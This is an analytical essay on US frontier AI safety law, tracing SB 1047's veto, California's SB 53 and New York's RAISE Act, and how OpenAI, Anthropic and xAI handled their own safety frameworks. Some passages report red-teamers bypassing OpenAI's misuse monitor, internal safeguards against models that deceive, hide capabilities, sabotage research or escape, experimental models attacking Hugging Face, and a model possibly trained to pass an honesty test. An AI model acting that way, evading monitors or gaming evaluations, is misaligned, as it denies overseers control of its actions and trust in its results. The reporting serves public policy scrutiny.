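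Anthropic argued that a developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it, because it can train a model to refuse. A laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from planning an attack on its laptop, so courts don't blame it. This difference is a good reason to hold a developer liable for harm that someone else intended. But under the proposal, a court would decide whether the developer's plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards", and a judge will have trouble establishing what those were if nobody knew before the catastrophe. Good practice may emerge in the meantime, as Anthropic hoped, but the earliest catastrophes would be the hardest to judge.

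The final bill adopted this part of the proposal and listed four things for a court to weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison with other companies gave developers a reason to avoid having the worst plan in the industry, but less reason to improve if everyone's plan was weak.

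### When the threat of a lawsuit fails

Liability works best when the company can pay for the damage. Suppose Heron's developer is worth $20 billion, and safeguards that cost it $30 million in delayed sales would cut the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The safeguards are worth $500 million to society but only $20 million to the company's owners, because the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it has. The owners would do better financially to skip the safeguards, even if they were certain to lose in court. The state's $10 million fine hardly matters, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it is worth $10,000.

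A company worth trillions of dollars could pay such a judgment, so liability would deter it more than a startup that had raised just enough to train one large model. A large company might respond by putting the model in a subsidiary with few assets. Under the final bill, a court could hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would frustrate recovery. The bill also voided contracts that shifted the liability to customers. But neither clause would help recover damages that the whole group could not afford to pay.

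The threat also weakens if a court may never connect the harm to the model. Someone building a biological weapon might get troubleshooting advice from Heron, planning help from a rival's model and the rest from textbooks. An investigator would have to find out which model had helped, then show that its contribution was material and that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found the information elsewhere. If the developer thinks the case has an even chance of failing, the safeguards are worth $10 million to its owners instead of $20 million. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care that harms could be traced to their models. That would help when the model runs on the developer's computers and leaves logs there, but much less when someone has downloaded a copy.

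Liability is weakest against the outcomes that most worry supporters of these laws. A pandemic that kills a large part of the population, or an AI system that people can no longer control, could leave nobody to sue, no court able to hear the case, or no way to collect damages.

Anthropic thought the approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against catastrophes they didn't believe in, though "at their own peril". This seems to me a serious weakness, partly because most of the peril would fall on other people. Also, a manager who sees no chance of a catastrophe expects to pay no damages for one, however large they would be, whereas a fine for skipping a test works even on someone who thinks the test is pointless.

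Liability for negligence also existed before the bill. According to Mowshowitz, the bill's main additions were that, after a disaster, courts would have the developer's protocol and risk assessment as evidence and the attorney general would clearly have the right to sue. These would have helped, but not enough to make up for the loss of the earlier fines. Liability remains useful for damage that a company can afford to pay for and investigators can trace, and it gives developers a reason to fix dangers that no regulator has thought of. For larger catastrophes, a penalty must be imposed before the harm occurs to have much effect.

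### Anthropic's view of the final bill

In a letter to Newsom dated August 21, 2024, and signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. The company now believed, though it wasn't certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, and that serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years.

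Several of Anthropic's requests had failed. Developers still had to report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days Anthropic wanted, and cloud companies still had to check the identity of customers buying very large amounts of computing. Anthropic also worried that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. It was concerned about the audits too, because a state agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would then have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Developers would not have had to adopt an auditor's recommendations, but Anthropic feared that badly written rules could lead auditors to focus on things other than safety.

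The letter was more direct than the July one about the limits of disclosure. Some companies still had no safety framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing specifically stopped a company from misleading people about its test results. Requiring publication and honesty would fix much of that, but on its own it would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. Anthropic also wanted a firmer incentive, and suggested stronger liability, insurance rules or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.

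This is a significant admission, because Anthropic had just argued against most enforcement before harm occurs. Unlike liability, insurers and private regulators could also demand changes while there is still time to make them. Anthropic said that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practice was better established, as they do for aircraft and cars. That would put the earliest date between August 2026 and August 2027.

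### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 49 to 15, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced, and the Senate followed 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress, but he rejected this bill's approach.

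Newsom objected mainly that the bill judged models by their cost and computing power rather than their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as large ones, and that regulating only the large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right about the gap in coverage, because the final bill kept the $100 million floor and would have missed a dangerous model that cost less to train.

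Whether this justified a veto is less clear. The veto left small models unregulated and also kept the proposed duties from applying to large ones. Newsom offered no evidence that the bill would have given people a false sense of security, and the legislature could have addressed the gap by adding a test for dangerous capabilities in smaller models. But developers would then again have been unsure before training whether a model would be covered, which legislators had tried to avoid by using computing power as the threshold.

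He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection fits catastrophic misuse poorly, though it would be strong against a law about biased hiring software, where the harm depends on the use. A general chatbot that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if nearly all its users ask it for recipes, and its developer can't know in advance which user will ask for help making a pathogen.

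Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and to keep pace with them. The bill was somewhat flexible, since developers wrote their own protocols and reviewed them every year. His demand for evidence is harder to assess, because tests can show that models are becoming more capable but not how often a catastrophe will follow, and he did not say how much evidence would be enough.

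Senator Scott Wiener's office published the sponsors' response to the veto in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed the criticism while the bill could still be amended. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", pointing to the leading AI researchers who had helped write it. He also warned that the veto left developers with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce. Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety.

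Senator Scott Wiener was right about the commitments, and the timing of the criticism was unhelpful. But the charge of inconsistency is weaker, since a law can cover too few models and still require too much of those it covers. He also did not answer the point about small, dangerous models in his statement. Newsom turned to a group of academics and industry experts for advice. The following year, Wiener's office described SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. This time Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill before the governor had to decide.

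## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: disclosure aimed at catastrophic harm

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe, follow those plans and tell the truth about them. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 does neither. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but the version that takes effect in January 2027 copies most of California's text.

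### The case for "trust but verify"

After his veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. It based its advice on the principle "trust but verify", under which companies would choose their own methods but would have to show their evidence. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it.

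Disclosure also addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked evidence. A disclosure law makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use to decide whether to go further. Ziosi and colleagues justify SB 53 this way in their Carnegie report.

The experts did not think disclosure was enough, however. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes their reasoning that developers can disclose only what they know, while outside assessors are more numerous, more varied in background and have no commercial tie to the company. The group therefore called third-party assessment "essential". SB 53 implements disclosure much more fully than third-party assessment.

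### What developers must do

Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company above both the computing threshold and the $500 million revenue line, counting its affiliates' revenue. Under the text in AGORA, such a company must:

- publish a framework and comply with it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's files, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.
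- publish a model report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results.
- send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
- report critical safety incidents to the same office.
- give staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law.
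- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

The whistleblower rule fills a gap that the expert group had noticed. A company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports the release may have no protection. SB 53 makes it illegal under state law for a company to violate its own safety framework, so the employee can report the violation to the attorney general with legal protection.

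A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has fewer duties under SB 53. It must publish basic facts about each model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to publish or report.

SB 53 specifies no test, safeguard or level of safety. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law holds each company to its own chosen methods.

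The company can also change its limits. The framework in the Heron example barred the release of any model that more than doubled volunteers' success rate, and Heron nearly quadrupled it. The company could change "doubled" to "quadrupled" and release Heron unchanged. It would have to publish the new limit and a justification within 30 days, so on a literal reading, the public might learn of the change only after the release. SB 1047's March text would have made this harder because it required developers to specify passing results before training.

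Anthropic gave the best reason to expect some benefit anyway when it argued, in its letter of support, that competition could tempt developers to cut back the safety and disclosure programmes they had adopted voluntarily. SB 53 requires a company that weakens its framework to disclose the change publicly and explain it. This is an obstacle only if customers, staff or officials object strongly enough to change the company's mind.

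### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk matters because it sets the limits of what a framework has to cover. It has six elements, and a risk must meet all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, so a model that never leaves the company can create one.
3. That activity would contribute materially to the harm.
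4. The harm is large enough: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a listed crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Even then, the definition leaves out risks from publicly available information and from lawful activity of the federal government.

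Suppose Heron's developer releases it without the filter. Three people with little training spend months asking it why their cultures keep dying, follow its advice, and release a pathogen that kills 300. This clearly meets the definition because the company's own trial made the risk foreseeable, the advice was expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the three could not have diagnosed those particular failures from a textbook.

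Suppose a hospital chain uses Heron to summarise patients' notes. Over a year, Heron misstates a dozen doses, and twelve patients suffer serious injuries. These injuries clearly fall outside the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, because there are too few victims, each error is a separate incident, and the model did none of the things the definition lists.

Finally, suppose a criminal gang uses Heron to attack a hospital network. Heron finds the flaws and writes the code, while a gang member reads and approves each step. Eighty patients die, and the attack causes $2 billion in damage. Heron contributed materially, and the harm exceeds both limits, but the event falls outside the definition because a human oversaw the attack. If the gang had given Heron one instruction and left it to work alone, the same deaths would probably have counted. A developer can therefore leave attacks that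 a human oversees out of its framework.

The July 8, 2025 version of the bill would have covered the gang's attack, because it listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that ordinary software can already assist in a cyberattack. This is a fair reason to exclude attacks that would have succeeded without a frontier model. The final wording also excludes attacks that only a frontier model made possible, if a person supervised them.

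Legislators also narrowed the fifth element. The July 8 bill counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. That wording would have covered a model that, working alone, stole $50,000 from each of 30,000 people over six months, a total of $1.5 billion. Under the final wording, the developer could argue that these were 30,000 separate incidents.

### How the bill changed in 2025

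SB 53 grew stricter in July 2025 and more lenient in September.

| Provision | Bill of July 8 | July 16 amendments | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for large developers | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Exclusions for public information and lost share value | None | None | Both |
| Good-faith exception for false statements | No | No | Yes |
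| Maximum fine | Left open | $10,000 to $10 million, by seriousness | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's files | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Model first crosses its developer's own danger threshold | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the July amendments in detail. Its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), mostly gives one general reason for the later amendments, "to address opposition concerns". The letters from industry describe many of those concerns.

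The committee added audits because it thought companies should not evaluate themselves, and delayed them until 2030 because few firms could yet do the work. The auditor would have determined whether the developer had substantially followed its framework and whether any part of the framework was too unclear to tell. People who commented on the expert group's draft had warned that AI auditing lacked agreed standards. That is a serious problem if an auditor must judge whether a model is safe, but much less so for these two questions, and the delay had already allowed time to train auditors. Losing the second question is especially unfortunate, because it is hard to hold a company to a commitment that nobody can interpret. Illinois has since made audits compulsory.

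The committee wanted to exempt startups and took the $100 million revenue threshold from a proposal by Anthropic. After the threshold rose in September, the Chamber of Commerce coalition complained that the bill covered too few companies. It argued that small firms can build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and pointed out that the expert group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's models fall below the bill's computing threshold, so the bill would not have covered them whatever the revenue threshold.

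Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53 with much the same gap. According to the law's preamble, smaller companies' models may need further legislation. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation.

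The expert group had advised legislators to focus on what models add to existing dangers, such as those from search engines, and the coalition wanted the bill to follow that advice. The exclusion for public information does so, but leaves room to argue about what counts as "substantially similar" information. It is usefully limited to information available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers.

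The committee called the exclusion of lost share value a clarification. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack costs a company $50 million in repairs and knocks $2 billion off its market value. Without the exclusion, the fall in the share price could make a moderate incident count as a catastrophe. The drawback is that the exclusion applies even if the fall is permanent and wipes out people's savings.

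In July the coalition asked legislators to ban only false statements that a company made intentionally, or at least recklessly. The final exception is narrower, excusing a false statement only if the company made it in good faith *and* it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes the results of careless tests could still break the law. This gives developers a reason to check their results, which SB 1047's perjury clause did not. The weakness is that "reasonable" may come to mean whatever most developers do.

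In the July version, the $10 million maximum fine applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time, although the committee described the change as a cut from $10 million to $1 million. The July limit for an unknowing and harmless violation, such as a late report, was $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days. The final law has no grace period and sets a single limit of $1 million for all violations, although the amount must depend on severity. The coalition therefore called $1 million excessive for a "possible paperwork error", which was a fair objection for minor mistakes, but the limit for deliberate and repeated violations is a tenth of what it was in July.

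**Incidents.** Under the final definition, a developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any loss of control or theft of the model's files that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this last kind of incident must be reported even if no one has been harmed. If foreign spies copied Heron's files, its developer would not have to tell the state until the theft hurt someone. The July amendments would have required the developer to report the theft itself, and to report even earlier, when Heron first crossed the company's own danger threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins accept that the higher bar for reporting lowers companies' costs, but warn that governments may learn too little to deal with future harms. In July 2026,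 a breach at Hugging Face tested the definition.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

Suppose a developer could release a model one week earlier by skipping a test that its framework requires. Whether the fine deters the developer depends on how much the extra week is worth and how likely the attorney general is to find out, sue and win.

The smallest company that SB 53 can fine has just over $500 million in annual revenue, or about $9.6 million a week. The table compares this company with one that takes in $20 billion a year. For both, the assumptions are that the new model adds 10% to revenue while it is on sale, that half of that added revenue is profit, and that there is a one in five chance of the maximum fine.

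| | $500 million a year | $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in one week | $9.6 million | $385 million |
| Profit from releasing a week earlier | $480,000 | $19.2 million |
| Expected fine for one violation | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected fine for three violations | $600,000 | $600,000 |

The limit applies to each violation, so the number of violations matters. A company that skips a test, omits this from its model report and then claims to have followed its framework has arguably committed three. For the smaller company, three expected fines exceed the profit from a week, so the law might deter it. The larger company would gain about 32 times what it expected to pay. Even if it were certain to pay all three fines, it would lose only $3 million. With a one-in-five chance of being fined, a single fine would have to exceed $96 million to make waiting worthwhile.

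These assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The early release is worth less because many customers would have bought the model a week later anyway, but it could be worth much more if it beat a rival to market. One in five may also be too high, since no auditor or inspector looks for violations. But a company sued by the state could also lose customers, staff and investors, and those losses, unlike the fine, grow with the size of the company.

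Unlike the final text of SB 1047, SB 53 also does not itself give the attorney general power to seek an order stopping a release. The fine punishes companies for breaking their promises, not for making weak ones, so the cheapest way to avoid it may be to promise less.

### New York's RAISE Act

As passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace all of it with California's text (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law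 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also describes pressure from the technology industry.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, in return for legislators' promise to amend it. She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026.

Her complaint was reasonable when applied to the release bar, because people can disagree about how much risk is unreasonable. But the amendments removed the bar instead of defining it. California's text is no more specific, since it doesn't require models to meet any level of safety.

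The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, its computing threshold and its $500 million revenue line. It contains no audits and no whistleblower protections, and it doesn't let private citizens sue. It is stricter than SB 53 in several ways:

- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, instead of 15 days after discovering it.
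- The framework must describe the company's methods "in detail".
- A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the state's agreement.
- The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The higher fine for repeat offenders would make little difference to a company with $20 billion in revenue. The new office within the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law may matter more. Large developers will fund the office, and the department can write rules, a power California gave no agency, so it could specify how much detail a framework needs.

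Under the amended act, a large developer still may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and has paid its share of the office's costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). It must renew the statement every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

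## What companies wrote and did under SB 53

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, and treated it as a high cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had never meant to require those safeguards for a model like this one. SB 53 requires each company to follow its own framework, so the dispute was about what OpenAI's framework meant.

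### What OpenAI had promised

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's plan for dangerous capabilities. When GPT-5.3-Codex was released, Fortune (2026) reported that under the framework OpenAI will not release a model rated "high" in any area it covers without first putting safeguards in place. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws.

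OpenAI required a model to pass three tests before rating it High in cybersecurity, though passing them was not sufficient: professional-level hacking puzzles, a set of known flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that the model had to attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, although the gap on the web applications was small (87% against 90%). Sam Altman wrote on X that the new model "hits 'high'", but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was this capable. It couldn't rule it out, so it applied the High rating as a precaution.

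Because of the rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, ran an automated monitor over conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Testers then spent 3,526 hours trying to get past the monitor. They found six methods that worked on every sample request and 14 that worked on most, along with 132 examples that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a method that succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI judged that its other layers of protection were enough, released the model and promised to fix the gaps. SB 53 had no bearing on that decision because it doesn't require a model to achieve any particular result.

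The Midas Project's complaint concerned a different requirement in the framework, which also called for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) when OpenAI's own staff use a model on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives people or hides what it can do, as Fortune (2026) explained when the issue came up again in July. The concern is that a model good at hacking might break out of the company's systems or sabotage its research, which filters on customers' requests do not prevent.

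OpenAI accepted that this risk was becoming more serious. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not stop harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI conceded that this protection against harm was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report", its formal account of whether safeguards are sufficient. But it thought the monitoring gave some sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave.

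In a note at the end of the same passage, OpenAI explained why it released the model anyway. It said it had "recently realized" that its framework could seem to require these safeguards for every High cybersecurity model before staff used it. It wrote that it had meant they were necessary only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It promised to make this explicit in a later version.

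In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was unconvinced. He had read the relevant documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Gallagher wrote that article for the Midas Project, which made the accusation against OpenAI, so it presents the accuser's side.

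The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is a strong point, because the company had to consult the framework to decide which safeguards a High rating required. It should have noticed any problem with the wording then and published a correction. Instead, the public learned of the narrower meaning on the day it first made a difference.

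### Why a breach is hard to prove

If the attorney general had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state would first have had to persuade a court that the critics' reading of OpenAI's safety framework was correct. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have offered drafts and emails to show what it meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks.

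The state could also have accepted OpenAI's reading and tried to show that the model did have long-range autonomy. But OpenAI had no robust test or set threshold for that ability. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The spokesperson said these tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of completing tasks alone.

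The system card itself includes some evidence for the critics. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. This evidence is inconclusive, partly because OpenAI did not describe how much the government's experts guided the model. And without a threshold, nobody can tell whether tens of hours is long enough to count.

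OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not tell whether the model met its High standard for hacking, so it assumed that it did. It could not reliably measure long-range autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, its own reading of the framework would have required them. There may be a good reason for the difference, since the model had passed every hacking test and OpenAI's experts thought it lacked autonomy, but the law did not require the company to give one.

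The easiest part of the case would have been showing that the existing safeguards fell short, because OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring did. The disclosure worked in that it told outsiders about a weakness in the company's internal controls that they could hardly have found themselves, though the admission did not establish that the weakness was illegal.

An ambiguous framework also makes it easier for a company to use SB 53's good-faith exception for false statements, since more than one reading may be reasonable.

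Clear wording therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than vague wording. Heron's hypothetical framework set a numerical limit, so anyone who saw the trial's result could tell that releasing the model would break the rule. If the framework had barred models that gave "substantial help in conjunction with operational autonomy", the same result would have led to a dispute over definitions. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The low floor makes the law easy to obey, but it also lets a company write rules so loose that nobody can show it has broken them. The July 2025 version of the bill would have had auditors look for this problem, starting in 2030.

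### What the attorney general has done

The attorney general's office told Beatrice Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Later in the year, it took public action against OpenAI over a different event, a July cyberattack by experimental OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. Its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says the office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, but gives no details of that work. Attorney General Rob Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

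The office has been "beefing up" its in-house AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. That expertise could matter a good deal because SB 53 created no inspectors, and a lawyer who cannot judge a claim about long-range autonomy has little chance of challenging it.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its title page the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, neither of which SB 53 provides for. The penalties are smaller, though. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California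 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another statute.

In its lawsuit, the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The court has not yet ruled, but if it agrees, a safety promise could have legal force because customers and the public relied on it, whether or not the company made it under SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published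 detailed reports since the attack.

### One framework for the law and another for everything else

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. It kept its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Kira Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* reports that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. In February, before the split, OpenAI's critics treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding.

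Anthropic's original voluntary policy and its compliance framework differ most in what happens when a model becomes dangerous. Gallagher summarises the voluntary policy as conditional promises that, if a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would "implement safeguard Y, or pause". By Gallagher's account, the compliance framework also sorts risks into tiers but attaches "no binding mitigations" to them. If a new model gave real help with biological weapons, the voluntary policy would have obliged Anthropic to add a safeguard or pause, while the compliance framework, if Gallagher is right, would put the model in a higher tier and leave the company to decide what to do next.

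Critics infer that legal duties push companies to promise less. Companies do have an incentive to do so, since the state can't fine them for breaking promises they left out. The timing also fits, since Anthropic wrote the thinner document for the new law. Gallagher adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

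OpenAI presents the split between its two documents differently, saying that the Preparedness Framework still goes beyond what the law requires and that the newer document sets out the part regulators can enforce. A single document can also address two sets of rules. OpenAI's newer document covers harmful manipulation, which the European rules include but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not, so on that subject it goes further than SB 53 requires. Anthropic told California legislators in 2024 that safety frameworks were still "wet clay", and a company that expects to revise an untested commitment within months has reason not to make it legally binding.

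Kira Nolan sees a benefit in the split because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy the night before a launch but cannot quietly weaken one that the law enforces. SB 53 does, however, let a company weaken its legal framework publicly. Nolan also concedes that OpenAI's new document required only what the company already claimed to do, and that a company could use the split to keep its ambitious language in the voluntary policy, where nobody can enforce it.

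Some legal limits still apply to the voluntary documents. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, and California is now testing whether older consumer law covers broken safety promises. A company that claims to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore face legal liability, though it can avoid this by changing the policy first.

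### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024, when they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

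Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said in remarks quoted by Gallagher that one reason for the change was the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old rule. An honest finding that a model was dangerous could have forced a very expensive slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

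Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts the same pressure, since a firm that must pay to fix whatever it finds has a reason not to look thoroughly. OpenAI faced this pressure too, because finding that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that the company did not have ready. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to check such conclusions, though it doesn't show that OpenAI reached its own dishonestly.

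The new policy is weaker evidence that SB 53 made Anthropic promise less, because Anthropic blamed competition and the promise it dropped was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law did not cover. If that policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would have required the company to publish and explain the change, which it did anyway. A duty that applied equally to Anthropic's rivals would have addressed Kaplan's complaint, but SB 53 does not require any company to promise a pause.

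### Two more disputes over a company's own rules

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had written an unusually clear rule. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's answer was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

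Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models because they act on a computer rather than only answering questions. That is plausible, and even if it were wrong, an exception that a company announces only after a model has failed the test deserves suspicion. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. The company may have improved the model until it passed, as the rule intended. It may also have trained the model for the test without making it much more honest elsewhere. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

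The number let outsiders see at once that 71.9 was more than 50. The argument then moved to whether the rule covered the model at all, which was also the issue in OpenAI's defence. But the Grok Code Fast 1 episode happened before SB 53 was law, so it illustrates how companies treated their frameworks when they faced no legal consequences.

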